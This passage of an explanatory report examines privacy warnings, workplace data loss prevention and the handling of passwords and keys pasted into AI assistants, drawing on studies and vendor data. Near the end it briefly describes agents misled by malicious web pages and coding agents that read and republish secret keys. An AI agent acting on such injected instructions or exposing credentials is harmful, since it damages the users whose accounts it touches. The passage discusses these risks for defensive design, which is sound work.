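Some rejections were less well founded. One person dismissed a flag on a fifteenth wedding anniversary because plenty of people have been married for fifteen years. Krsek and colleagues point out that far fewer people married exactly fifteen years ago than use Reddit. They add that the anniversary could identify someone when combined with other details, which is Solove's problem of accumulation. Six of the 21 users wanted the tool to consider their earlier posts. That would help, but a tool that does this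 for private chats has to keep a record of those chats.

Telling people what kind of risk a flag refers to made them more likely to agree with it. They agreed with 65% of flags that had a label such as "health" or "location", and 46% of flags that had no label. But they changed 16.4% of the labelled passages and 12.5% of the unlabelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sixteen of the 21 participants wanted more than a label. They asked how serious the risk was, how somebody might use the detail against them, and how they could reword the passage without spoiling it.

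People writing to an assistant have a different audience from people posting on Reddit. Many of the Reddit users feared that an estranged relative or a former partner would recognise them, which is less of a worry in a private chat. They might have accepted fewer flags on a message to a chatbot, or they might have been more bothered by a company reading their words than by a crowd of strangers doing so. The study shows more about how people reason about flags than about how often they would act on them elsewhere.

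### Putting a number on the risk

One way to explain a risk is to estimate how many people fit the description a user has given of herself. About 170 million women live in the United States, and about 11 million of them play tennis. Each further detail reduces the number of people who fit, usually called k, and someone guessing at random among them would have a one in k chance of being right.

Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied how people would react to such estimates. They drew comic strips about characters with good reason to stay anonymous, such as Emma, who wants advice about a former partner who is harassing her online. A tool shows Emma how identifiable her draft makes her, and the last panel is empty. The researchers asked 44 Reddit users to each write what happened next in three strips.

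In 98 of the 132 stories, the character became more aware of the risk. In 87, the character made moderate edits and still sought help. But in 25, the character gave up on posting, deleted the post or left Reddit. Characters were often anxious, and in several stories they cut so much that the replies were too general to help.

Some participants misread the numbers. One saw an estimate that only 20 people fitted the description, took it to mean one in every 20 people worldwide (about 400 million), and wrote that the character felt relieved. The researchers tried five designs, including the bare number, a meter, and a rating of low, moderate or high, but participants did not clearly prefer any of them.

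These are stories, and people asked to finish a comic strip may prefer a dramatic ending, so they can't show how many real users would stay silent. They do show that an accurate warning can do harm even when the user is free to ignore it, because Emma loses the advice she needed. Krsek and colleagues recommend that a tool suggest safer wording, or another way to get support if the risk is too high. They also want it to explain, in plain language and without frightening people into silence, where the risk estimate comes from and how an attacker could use the details.

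The meter's design draws on the meters that rate new passwords. Earlier research, which Krsek and colleagues summarise, found that strict password meters led people to choose much stronger passwords, while lenient ones made little difference. Copying that strictness here would be a mistake, because a stronger password is only a little harder to remember, but a post or prompt with fewer details may no longer get the answer the user wanted.

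An estimate of k is also more useful on Reddit than with an assistant, because the company running the assistant usually knows whose account a message came from, however many people share the user's age and hobbies. The estimate would matter more if the chats were read by contractors who couldn't see usernames, or by a stranger who found a leaked transcript.

### After the novelty wears off

Repeated warnings may stop working because people get used to them and stop paying attention, an effect researchers call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which vague or frequent warnings had this effect. The same literature suggests that warnings that get in people's way can work better, but also annoy them.

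Two of the ten students found the panel tedious after about an hour. One complained that it appeared every time, even for names, which he didn't consider much of a risk. Yet the conditions favored the panel, because the documents were full of sensitive details and the detector never missed one of its own categories. In everyday use, where harmful disclosures are rarer, most interruptions could be pointless.

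Longer trials outside the laboratory began with social media. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues used research on soft paternalism to design three nudges that asked Facebook users to consider what they were about to post. A six-week field trial with 28 Facebook users then tested two nudges. One reminded users of the post's audience, and the other imposed a short delay during which they could cancel the post.

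The reminders prevented some unintended disclosures without being much of a burden, while people found the delay both useful and annoying. The reminder gave people a fact they might have forgotten, whereas the delay gave them only time. An assistant could offer a similar reminder, for instance that the company's reviewers may read the conversation. It might not work as well, though, because chatbot users rarely find out who has read their messages, while Facebook users who forget their audience may soon hear from someone who saw the post.

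Users also seem to need a way to act on reminders. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) gave smartphone users nudges about the data their apps collected and a permission manager to control that collection. They found that the two complemented each other.

The longest of these tests on real chatbot use lasted two weeks. Elangovan and colleagues gave 45 frequent users a browser extension that checks each exchange and adds a small notice beneath the reply if it finds a problem. Most of the extension's 14 categories of problem concern the chatbot's behaviour, such as flattery or invented facts, but one covers private information, including passwords. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks of AI, but the researchers found that this awareness did not necessarily lead to any discernible change in the users' behaviour.

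The extension notifies users only after the chatbot has replied, which is too late to prevent the disclosure. To produce the notice, it also sends the exchange, including any key the user pasted, to another language model, by default one from a different company.

The trial is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Seven of the ten students said the panel had made them think more about privacy or take more care with what they sent. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues did not observe the students' later chats, and users of the browser extension had made similar claims about their awareness.

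Before the sessions, three of the ten students mentioned replacing individual details as a way to protect information, and at least a week afterwards all ten did. Their views on why privacy matters barely changed, perhaps because only two opened the panel's questions and answers on the subject and only one read any of them. The number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one, even though the panel had displayed a shortcut to that setting. The students remembered what they had practised, which suggests that people learn more from a tool when it lets them replace a detail than when it explains the risk.

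### Informing a choice or steering it

Mill and Feinberg could both welcome a warning that gives the user a fact and leaves the decision to her. Some of the evidence fits that description, because users decided according to their own priorities. The student with the car lease thought about whether dates of birth mattered, and the Reddit users kept what was important to their posts.

Other people seem to have gone along with the tool. One student said she was usually fine with sharing names, but replaced them because the panel made it easy. Another had not realised that an address or a date of birth was important, and concluded from the flag, "But I guess it is." She may have learned something, or she may have deferred to software that would have flagged the details anyway.

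In the interview experiment, the researchers classified 148 edits from the AI-assisted group, and 146 of them used one of the two kinds of replacement the tool offered. After the editing, the researchers asked everyone in the two editing groups whether they would also share their unedited transcript. Participants could refuse and still receive full payment, but all of them agreed.

Participants may have trusted the researchers to keep the originals confidential. But people who badly wanted to keep their employer's name out of the study would surely have hesitated, so many of the edits probably expressed a mild preference at most. Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the edits: the underlining made people notice the details, and the buttons let them remove those details with a single click. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the underlining also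 got the buttons. A group with underlining alone would show how much of the effect came from pointing out the details.

Without the tool, however, the way the company presents choices would still influence users. One student noticed the training setting and said, "I would opt out of this." Then she read the description, which the researchers had copied from ChatGPT, and decided to let the company use her chats. Thaler and Sunstein illustrate this kind of influence with a cafeteria manager, who has to put the food somewhere and so affects what people choose.

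Steering users toward an edit does no harm if they lose nothing by accepting it. Rescriber replaces names with placeholders and restores them in the chatbot's reply, so a user who accepts the edit out of laziness still gets the letter she asked for. Steering matters more when the edit changes the request, as when IBM's tool dropped "affordable" from a question about diabetes treatment. A tool could make harmless edits with one click, but show users what their message would lose before they agree to an edit that changes the request.

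Some users would like more pressure. One Rescriber user valued the control it gave him but said it "doesn't necessarily force me" to share less. Two of the students wanted the panel to remember their choices and apply them in future. A tool that did so would redact details automatically at the user's request.

Such a rule works best for details that people always treat the same way. Every student had at least one such detail. Some, for example, always replaced social security numbers. Students treated names less consistently. One student suggested a single button that would replace everything, but when he worked through the tasks, he kept the names in the car contract so that the chatbot could tell him apart from the other people in it.

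## What happens when employers block sensitive text by default?

Many employers use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data and then logs it, warns about it or stops it from leaving the company. An administrator sets the rules for staff who never asked for them. Most of these rules protect the employer and its customers, so they aren't paternalistic, but their use shows how people react when software stops them by default. Most of the figures come from companies that sell the software.

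### Where the check happens

An organisation can check text on the employee's device, in the browser, on the network or inside the assistant's own service. Microsoft offers all four under the name Purview, and Google sells browser checks as part of Chrome Enterprise Premium. Each position leaves a gap:

| Where the check runs | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Text that someone pastes into a browser | Text that someone types by hand |
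| Browser | Typed text and uploaded files | Anything sent from a browser or profile without the rules |
| Network | Traffic that crosses the organisation's network | A phone on mobile data |
| Assistant's own service | Typed prompts, before the assistant processes them | In Microsoft's case, uploaded files |

Microsoft's software checks text on the device when a user pastes it, wherever the text came from. The employer can group websites and set different rules for each group, for example logging a paste into one site and blocking the same paste into another. Browser checks also cover typed text. In a Microsoft demonstration, a presenter typed sensitive text into the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Edge browser blocked it when the presenter pressed submit.

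The browser rules cover 21 AI services, including the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. On company-managed computers, they can also keep employees from opening those services in an unprotected browser. On other computers, Microsoft applies the rules only within the browser's work profile, so employees can avoid them by switching to a personal profile.

Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for offices, has its own check for the text an employee types into the prompt, but Microsoft says it can't scan files uploaded with the prompt. The check wouldn't help someone who uploads a forty-page document without knowing about the phone number on page thirty.

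### How a rule matches text

In Google's system, a rule combines an event, such as pasting text or uploading a file, with a condition and an action. The condition might be a ready-made data type, such as a US social security number, or a word list or regular expression that the administrator supplies. The administrator also sets how likely a match must be and how many different matches the text must contain. One of Google's example rules warns people only when they download a file containing more than 30 email addresses, so it would apply to a mailing list but not to an ordinary letter.

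Software can run a further test on some types of data. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the other digits, so software can repeat the calculation and reject about nine in ten random strings of the right length. Names and street addresses can't be checked this way.

Rules can also use facts that aren't in the text. Chrome can check which website the text came from, and whether someone is using a Google service with a work account or a personal one. So an employer can let employees put a spreadsheet in the company's Google Drive but not in their own. In the terms of contextual integrity, this rule depends on the recipient as well as the type of information. A detector that scans only the text can't apply such a rule.

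Blocking sensitive text by default doesn't take into account whether the task needs it. Microsoft gives the example of a company that bans Canadian street addresses from Copilot prompts. An employee there couldn't ask Copilot to lay out a letter if the prompt included a Toronto customer's street address.

### From logging to blocking

Google lets an administrator choose among three responses. "Audit only" lets the employee carry on and logs the event. "Allow with warning" shows a message and records the employee's choice to proceed. "Block" stops the action, and the administrator can add an explanation of up to 300 characters.

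Microsoft has a stricter middle step, "block with override", which holds the material until the employee overrides the block. For email, Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* lists the reasons an employee can give: the alert is a false alarm, the recipient is entitled to the data, her manager approved, or another reason she writes in up to 500 characters. Samuel Merritt University's *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data* shows that its staff see a notice naming the type of data, such as a credit card number, and must report a mistake or acknowledge the warning before the email goes.

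Microsoft considers overrides most useful when an organisation first introduces a rule, because the reasons employees give help the administrator correct it. But if the strictest rule a message breaks allows an override, using it also overrides every other rule the message breaks. An employee who correctly explains that a card number is a sample could therefore release a real customer's record in the same email.

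An employer can also test a rule before enforcing it. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches. If half the matches are legitimate letters to Toronto, the administrator can fix the rule before it blocks any prompts.

When a prompt contains sensitive data, the employer can also have Copilot answer it without searching the web. The employee still gets an answer, though perhaps a less current one, and outside search providers don't receive the data. The stricter option is to refuse the prompt. While Microsoft was testing that option, it warned that Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint might not make clear that a company policy had caused the refusal. An employee might then conclude that Copilot was broken.

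Logging disrupts employees the least, but it can be the worst option for their privacy. Microsoft's incident reports can include the matching text, the words around it and the name of the person who last changed it. Suppose the woman with the broken script asked about sertraline on a work computer, and her question matched a rule meant to protect patients' records. A rule that only logs would let her message through but might show her prescription to a compliance officer. She may be far more bothered by her employer knowing about it than by an AI company knowing.

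Overrides can have a similar drawback. In 2018, mikerowlandlondon asked a Microsoft forum about employees' reasons for overrides, in a post titled *Overrides and false positives in DLP policy end user experience*. One administrator replied that they got an alert for every override and followed up with the employee or a manager when the reason was unconvincing. This is one person's practice from years ago, but it shows why an employee might give up on a legitimate request instead of defending it.

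### How often staff trigger the rules

The most detailed figures come from Netskope, which sells data loss prevention software and uses anonymised data from its own customers. Its 2026 report covers October 2024 to October 2025. In the average organisation, 3% of generative AI users broke a data rule in a given month, with 223 violations between them. In the top quarter of organisations, 13% of users did, with about 2,100 violations a month.

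Netskope puts the usual volume at 18,000 prompts a month, which would mean about one violation for every 80 prompts, though this rate is rough because the report mixes averages and medians. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health and financial records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. That leaves at most 10% for passwords and keys, but these often appear inside code, so the software may have counted some of them as source code.

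A violation means that some text matched a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Netskope doesn't say how many of the 223 violations were false alarms, or how many the software stopped. An employer could estimate its own false alarms by checking a sample of flagged messages in its logs. Counting overrides wouldn't be enough, because people sometimes override correct alarms and obey false ones.

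Violations doubled over the year while prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope, which sells detection tools and so has an interest in the more alarming explanation, suspects that many leaks went undetected because half of all organisations have no enforceable data rules for generative AI. But coverage had barely changed, from 47% of organisations using DLP for generative AI in Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2025) to 50% in the later report. Poor coverage would explain the falling rate only if most of the new prompts came from unprotected organisations. The rate may also have fallen because people started using AI for more routine work, which involves less sensitive material.

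There is less evidence on how many people go ahead after a warning. Intelligent CIO Africa reported a Netskope finding from about 2024 that 57% of users changed what they were doing after a warning, which leaves 43% who didn't. Changing course could mean removing a customer's name, switching to an approved tool or abandoning the task. The same article said that 65% of enterprises used such warnings, while Netskope's 2025 report put the figure at 35% and described it as growing. Netskope must have changed its sample or its definition, so the 57% is hard to compare with later figures.

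The social media company Snap reported a larger effect. Its head of corporate security engineering said in Google's press release for Chrome Enterprise Premium that content transfers fell by 50% after Snap introduced restrictions and warnings for AI platforms and similar applications, according to The Stack. The figure also counts all transfers together, so it doesn't distinguish between employees sharing fewer secrets and employees asking for less help with harmless documents.

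Small changes in wording may matter a lot. In Netskope's *View from the Frontlines* (2023), the head of its New Zealand team describes an Australian customer that changed a button's label from "proceed" to "accept the risk". He says this greatly changed how many people went on to use the riskier app, though he gives no numbers. He thinks people began to read the warning they used to click through. The new label also made it clear that they would be to blame, which could put people off even if they never read the warning.

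### Samsung's ban and what replaced it

Samsung Electronics imposed a stricter rule than any of these. In the spring of 2023, one of its engineers reportedly uploaded sensitive information to ChatGPT. Just over a month later, according to Fortune (2023), the company banned employees from using such chatbots in their work and warned that they could be fired for breaking its security rules. It later said the ban was temporary.

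A ban on AI assistants doesn't rely on a detector that could miss an unusual secret. But it forbids asking for help tidying up a memo as strictly as uploading source code, and it works only if people obey it.

Samsung has since given its staff the tools it once withheld. Its semiconductor division, which already used Claude, opened access to ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, TechBriefly (2026) reports. The phone and appliance division introduced ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude the same day. Samsung chose the three after a pilot with 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's business service, now covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and the phone and appliance division worldwide, according to AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions*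 (2026).

This reversal doesn't prove the ban was a mistake. Samsung couldn't have bought ChatGPT Enterprise when it wrote the memo, because OpenAI launched the product later in 2023. Samsung also had commercial reasons to change its mind, since its chairman and OpenAI's chief executive had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 on a partnership.

A Samsung engineer with a business account can still paste source code into ChatGPT. But OpenAI now receives the code on different terms, because it doesn't train on business customers' data by default and has a contract that Samsung can enforce. Samsung has partly replaced limits on what its employees send with limits on what OpenAI may do with it, much as Solove recommends for privacy law.

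### Do blocks send people elsewhere?

Netskope acknowledges that blocking chatbots at work can lead employees to use them on personal devices or mobile networks instead. This counts against blocking, the simplest product Netskope sells, but the company also sells the warnings and content checks it recommends as alternatives.

Netskope's evidence for blocking comes from the launch of DeepSeek's R1 chatbot in January 2025. At the peak, people in 91% of organisations tried to use it, and 75% of organisations blocked it completely, mostly through existing rules against any AI tool they hadn't approved. In the average organisation, the software blocked 0.16% of users and let through 0.002%. Attempts then declined, which Netskope attributes partly to users adjusting to the blocks. But its software would have recorded the same decline if those users had switched to their phones.

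The figures on personal accounts are more informative, because they cover people still working where the software can monitor them. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users at work who used a personal account fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using an account managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. Netskope had predicted in its 2025 report that most would still be using personal accounts through 2026, so employers evidently moved people to approved accounts faster than it expected.

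The number of people using personal accounts probably still grew, because Netskope says the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. If an organisation had 100 AI users at the start, 78 of them would have used personal accounts. A year later, 141 of its 300 users (47%) would have done so. Many new users seem to have taken up approved accounts while most of the old ones kept using personal accounts, although the data can't show which individuals switched.

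The share of people who use both personal and employer-approved AI accounts rose from 4% to 9%. Netskope thinks this is because the approved tools lack features or convenience. Another likely reason is privacy from the employer. Someone with a question about an antidepressant, or about how to resign, has good reason not to ask it through an account her employer can inspect. An employer that tried to eliminate personal accounts would block these conversations along with the leaks.

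The companies that sell these controls also have a stake in which AI tools people use. Android Enterprise Community describes a ready-made Chrome rule that blocks unapproved AI sites but exempts Gemini, Google's own assistant. An employer that adopts the rule unchanged lets Google choose which assistant its staff can use, though exempting an approved tool is sensible because a block works better when people have an alternative.

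### An exception for the head of CISA

How well a block works also depends on who can get an exception. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend US federal networks against hackers. In January 2026, Politico reported that the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the report and the agency's response.

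The documents concerned government contracts. None was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", a label meant to keep sensitive material from the public. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time and had an approved alternative, DHSChat, which keeps what people type inside federal networks. Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May 2025, and the agency granted it.

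Officials told Politico that security sensors detected the uploads in August and raised several alerts in the first week alone. The alerts led senior officials to meet Gottumukkala to review his uploads and assess the damage. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software stopped the uploads. It seems to have worked like a log-only rule, which can prompt an investigation but can't retrieve a document that has already been uploaded.

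CISA disputes parts of this. It says that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", that his use was short and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July. That date fits the officials' account only if the alerts came weeks after the uploads.

The exception seems to have been too broad. The department could have let him use ChatGPT while blocking documents marked "for official use only". Both Google's and Microsoft's products can search for a fixed phrase like this, which is far easier to recognise than a name or a diagnosis. If the department had such a rule, as CISA's mention of controls might suggest, the rule evidently raised an alarm when it should have blocked the file.

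His rank made the exception harder to police. An administrator can question an ordinary employee's override or take it to the employee's manager, but many of the people who might have questioned Gottumukkala's request worked for him. One official, speaking anonymously to Politico, accused Gottumukkala of having "forced CISA's hand". The agency describes the permission as a temporary exception that it also gave to some other employees.

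In February, Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to request the documents, the terms of the permission and the findings of the department's review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files, one of the few protective steps still available. Later that month, the department moved Gottumukkala to another post. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) mentions the uploads among several concerns about his suitability, including a failed polygraph test that the department called unsanctioned. A senior official praised his work, so the move can't simply be attributed to the ChatGPT uploads.

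### What carries over to consumers

An employer's block covers data that belongs to the employer or its customers, while a consumer's medical history is her own. Someone using a chatbot for help at home also hasn't agreed to any such rules, as employees do when they take a paid job.

An employer has a financial reason to weigh leaks against false alarms, because it pays for the damage if a customer list leaks and for the time its staff lose when a block is wrong. The company behind a consumer assistant doesn't bear the full loss in either case. If a block is wrong, the user loses her evening, and if a key leaks, she or the clinic suffers most of the harm. The company mainly risks losing a customer or its reputation, which may lead it to block too little in one case and too much in another.

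Employers can also offer an approved tool, as Samsung and Homeland Security did. The nearest equivalent for a consumer is a small model on her own device, which is less capable. If an assistant just refuses her message, she can paste it within seconds into one run by another company, which may keep it for longer.

Consumer assistants could adopt some workplace methods, because those methods don't depend on who owns the data. An assistant could answer a question about sertraline without passing the user's dose to a search engine, as Copilot can. It could let a single email address through but point out a list of 300. It could also test a new rule in simulation before the rule interrupts anyone. The log from such a test would be a new record of users' secrets, so the test would have to run on their devices and report only totals.

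Employers' rules also matter to consumer assistants because many people use their personal accounts for work. When a user pastes a customer list into her own account, she may own the shop and have the right to decide what happens to the list, or she may work there and be breaking its rules. An employer's software can check which account she is using and where the list came from. The assistant has only the list, so it would have to ask her whose it is.

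## What should an assistant do with a pasted password or key?

A pasted key is easier to handle than a pasted customer list. The assistant can't tell from the list whether the user has the right to share it, but it hardly ever needs the key, whoever owns it. Many keys also have a format that software can recognise. Anyone who gets a live key can use it immediately, but its owner can cancel it, which makes every copy useless, and create a new one.

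No other common disclosure has all these features, so credentials look like the strongest case for protection by default. Some of the features are weaker in a chat, though. GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, warns that attackers typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds, but the warning is about places where attackers can find them, such as public code. A key in a private chat is safe from those attackers until someone breaches the provider, shares the conversation or misuses access to it.

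Owners also often fail to cancel leaked keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, among tested credentials that had leaked in public code on GitHub and still worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, emails people when it spots one in their public code, so some of these owners had probably received a warning. This is a reason to keep a key from leaving the user's device instead of relying on her to cancel it later.

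### GitHub's push protection

GitHub already protects developers this way on a large scale. When a developer sends ("pushes") code changes to GitHub, a feature called push protection searches them for known kinds of secret and rejects the push if it finds one. The developer can remove the secret or bypass the block by giving a reason, for example that the key is only for testing. GitHub acknowledges in *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) that a developer may sometimes need to push a real secret, for instance to end an outage quickly and deal with the secret afterwards.

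GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that push protection would be on by default for all pushes to public repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. Until then, users had to opt in. They can still turn it off, though GitHub advises them to leave it on and make exceptions. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, when a developer bypasses this personal protection, GitHub creates no alert unless the repository has its own protection too. So someone working alone can override the software without explaining why to a manager, unlike many employees whose companies block sensitive text.

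According to GitHub's newsletter (2025), push protection stopped 4 million secrets in 2024, while GitHub's scans found 39 million that had leaked. These figures don't measure the share of secrets that push protection catches, because the 39 million come from all of GitHub, whereas push protection is on by default only for public repositories, and that default began two months into the year.

### Why developers bypass a block

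GitHub shows each organisation how many blocks its developers bypass. The most detailed public evidence on bypasses comes from a different tool, used at an unnamed American software company. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 142,000 warnings from a year of the tool's use. Developers removed the suspected secret after 26% of warnings, abandoned the change after 22%, and bypassed 51%.

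The researchers then asked developers who had bypassed a warning in the past week whether it was right. They received 113 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It wasn't a real credential | 44% |
| It was real, and we won't remove it | 14% |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 14% |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 8% |
| It was already in the code | 6% |
| Another answer | 13% |

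Many of the false alarms were dummy passwords for tests or placeholders for real ones. Others were strings that only named a secret, such as the label of an entry in a password store. Developers who left real credentials in place often thought the risk was low or were working on something that would never reach customers. Only a quarter of the people invited to the survey replied. Although it was anonymous, developers who had exposed a real password may have been inclined to remember it as a false alarm.

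Removing a secret was also hard work. Developers who did so had to delete it from the project's history and often find another way for the program to get it. They made an average of 6.6 attempts to push their code, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. Removing a key from a message to an assistant is much easier. A tool can replace it with one click, while the user's own copy of the script keeps the real key and still runs. She would have less reason to bypass the tool than these developers had.

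### What still leaks

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, even though push protection was on by default all year. Code changes rose by 43%, so secrets per change fell slightly. GitGuardian partly credits push protection with keeping the number of secrets per repository stable.

Secret scanners often miss keys from new companies at first. GitGuardian gives the example of DeepSeek, whose keys it found 113,000 times in 2025. About 45% of all the secrets it found that year had no format tied to a particular service, and most ordinary passwords are of this kind. GitHub blocks only the kinds of secret it can recognise with few false alarms, so a chat tool that copied its rules would not block many of these.

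People also paste secrets into ordinary text. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack. According to GitGuardian, people often paste credentials there during urgent repairs because a colleague needs access quickly. People also leak secrets in bug reports. A later version of *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) shows these leaks rising slowly until 2024 and sharply in 2025. These cases resemble a chat with an assistant more closely than pushing code to a repository does, because the person is describing a problem and wants it fixed.

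### Warnings about passwords

*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's test of how people respond to a warning about a stolen password. Google released a browser extension that compared each login with more than 4 billion stolen ones, without revealing the login to the company. Nearly 670,000 people installed it over four weeks. It checked 21 million logins and found 316,531 that used a stolen username and password.

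Users chose a new password after 26% of the warnings, told the extension to ignore another 26%, and had done neither for the remaining 48% when the study ended. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones. But *Password change after breach* found that people's new passwords were often similar enough to the old ones to help an attacker guess them.

Thomas and colleagues gave their warnings a good chance of success. The extension warned users only when it had matched their exact username and password. It never warned them that just their email address had leaked, because they could do little about it. The users had also chosen to install a security tool, so they probably cared more about security than most people. Yet only a quarter of warnings led to a new password, so many users will probably leave a key working after an assistant mentions that they have pasted it.

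Windows 11 can warn people earlier, while they are typing. According to Microsoft, it can warn users who type their work or school password into a fake website, reuse it on another site, or store it in Notepad or an Office program such as Word. In the last case, Windows advises them to delete the password from the file but lets them keep working.

This feature watches for the password the user typed to sign in to the computer, so it can recognise a pet's name followed by a year, which a search for random-looking text would miss. It gives no warning if the user signed in with a PIN or a fingerprint, and it doesn't search existing documents.

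The warnings about password reuse and Notepad are off by default, although Microsoft recommends turning them on. Until an administrator turns them on, Windows can record unsafe typing and report it to Microsoft's security software without telling the user. An employer may find these records useful, but they help the user only if somebody acts on them.

A password manager could use the same method in a chat window. It already stores the user's passwords, so it could check her message for them on her own device before she sends it. It would catch only saved passwords but raise very few false alarms.

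### Keeping the secret from the model

A tool on the user's device can swap the clinic key for a placeholder and put it back in the reply, as Rescriber does with names. The AI company then never receives the key.

An agent that has to use the key needs a different arrangement. Suppose the woman asks an agent to repair the script and run it. Docker makes software for running programs in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited access to the rest of the computer. With the method in Docker's *Credentials*, she stores the key outside the sandbox and names the website it is for. The agent receives only a placeholder. When it sends a request to the booking system, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's internet traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real key. If someone tricked the agent into sending the placeholder to another website, that site would receive a useless string.

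Anthropic's *Secure deployment* suggests a similar proxy to developers who need extra security. The company also uses one when Claude Code, its coding agent, runs on the web. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the agent's side of the connection holds only a limited credential. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, for example that it is changing only the permitted part of the project, and then adds the real GitHub token. Without such checks, an agent misled by a malicious web page could cancel all the woman's appointments through the proxy, even if it had never seen the key.

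Agents that use a web browser have to get past login pages. One solution is to have a password manager fill in the form once the user approves. It can compare the site's address with the one it has saved, which protects the user from imitation sites. The browser then has to hide the completed form from the model, in screenshots and in the page's code.

The agent can also hand the browser back to the user, who types the password herself and then returns control. This works even if the site sends a code to her phone, but she has to be there, and the software must not record the screen while she types. With either method, the agent ends up logged in and can do whatever the account allows, so its actions still need to be limited even if it never sees the password.

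### When an agent finds the key by itself

A coding agent can pick up a key that nobody pasted. Programmers often keep keys in a configuration file called ".env" alongside their code. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) says these files shouldn't contain live keys but may, partly because smaller services don't always offer a test version. If Claude Code reads the file, its contents go to Anthropic's servers. A tool that checked only what the user typed would miss the key.

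Claude Code can read a project's files without asking, but users can write a rule that forbids it to read ".env". The rule covers Claude's file-reading tools and some common commands, but not a search through the whole folder or a separate program that opens the file. Telling Claude in a prompt to leave the file alone is weaker, because the software around the model does not enforce that instruction.

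A sandbox can give users firmer protection because it applies its limits to every program the agent starts. But according to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a third-party tutorial, some credential files in users' home folders stay readable unless they change another setting. That setting can block access to a credential or show the agent a stand-in value.

A user who blocks an agent from reading ".env" may leave several other copies of the same secrets within its reach. GitGuardian analysed secrets that malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them automated systems for building and testing code. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

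The agent may then copy the key into code it helps publish. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes that named Claude Code as a co-author in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The rate for Claude Code fell after August and roughly matched that of human programmers by December. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) reports that GitHub made its secret scanning available inside AI coding agents in 2026. The scan can catch a key before the agent publishes it, but the model may already have read the key.

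GitHub protects users unless they opt out, while Claude Code users have to know about the problem and write the correct rules. Anthropic could make protection the default by showing the model stand-in values for recognisable keys and letting users opt out. Most programming tasks would go just as well.

### Replying to a message that contains a key

If none of these protections was in place and the assistant received the woman's whole message, it could write this before the repaired script: "Your script contains what looks like a live key for the clinic's booking system. This chat now holds a copy, so it's safest to replace the key. I've put a placeholder where the new one should go." She might miss a warning at the end if she copied the script and left.

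The assistant should also tell her how to replace the key. She can create a new one, put it in the script on her own computer, check that the script works, and then cancel the old one. This order keeps the script running, and a few minutes' delay adds little risk while the key is only in a private chat. If she had posted the script publicly, she should cancel the key first. She may have to ask the clinic to do this, and she should check whether anything else uses the same key. Deleting the chat also helps, but she still needs to replace the key because the provider may keep a copy of the chat for another 30 days.

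Someone who has pasted a password needs slightly different advice, because people often use the same password on several sites. She should change it on every site where she uses it, to something unrelated to the old one.

The assistant should not repeat the key, even to show which string it means. A user who missed the key in a script she asked the assistant to fix might also miss it in the repaired version, and could forward that version to a friend or share a link to the chat. A line number is enough to identify the key. The sample message in Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* gives the file, the line and only the first few characters of the key.

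An assistant with internet access shouldn't try the key to see whether it is live, because she asked for a repair and did not authorise anyone to enter the clinic's system. A failed test would not prove much either. GitGuardian reports that companies that deal only with secrets they have confirmed as valid miss 46% of the critical ones, because software cannot verify many of them automatically.

Refusing to repair the script would protect nobody, because the provider already has the key. It might also send the woman to another assistant, whose provider would then have a copy too. If the refusal covered the whole message, she would also get no answer about sertraline, which has nothing to do with the key. A refusal makes sense when someone wants help using a credential that clearly isn't theirs to use, such as a former partner's email password. But that refusal protects the account's owner,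 and it would be right even if the user had not pasted the password.

### Dummy keys and deliberate sharing

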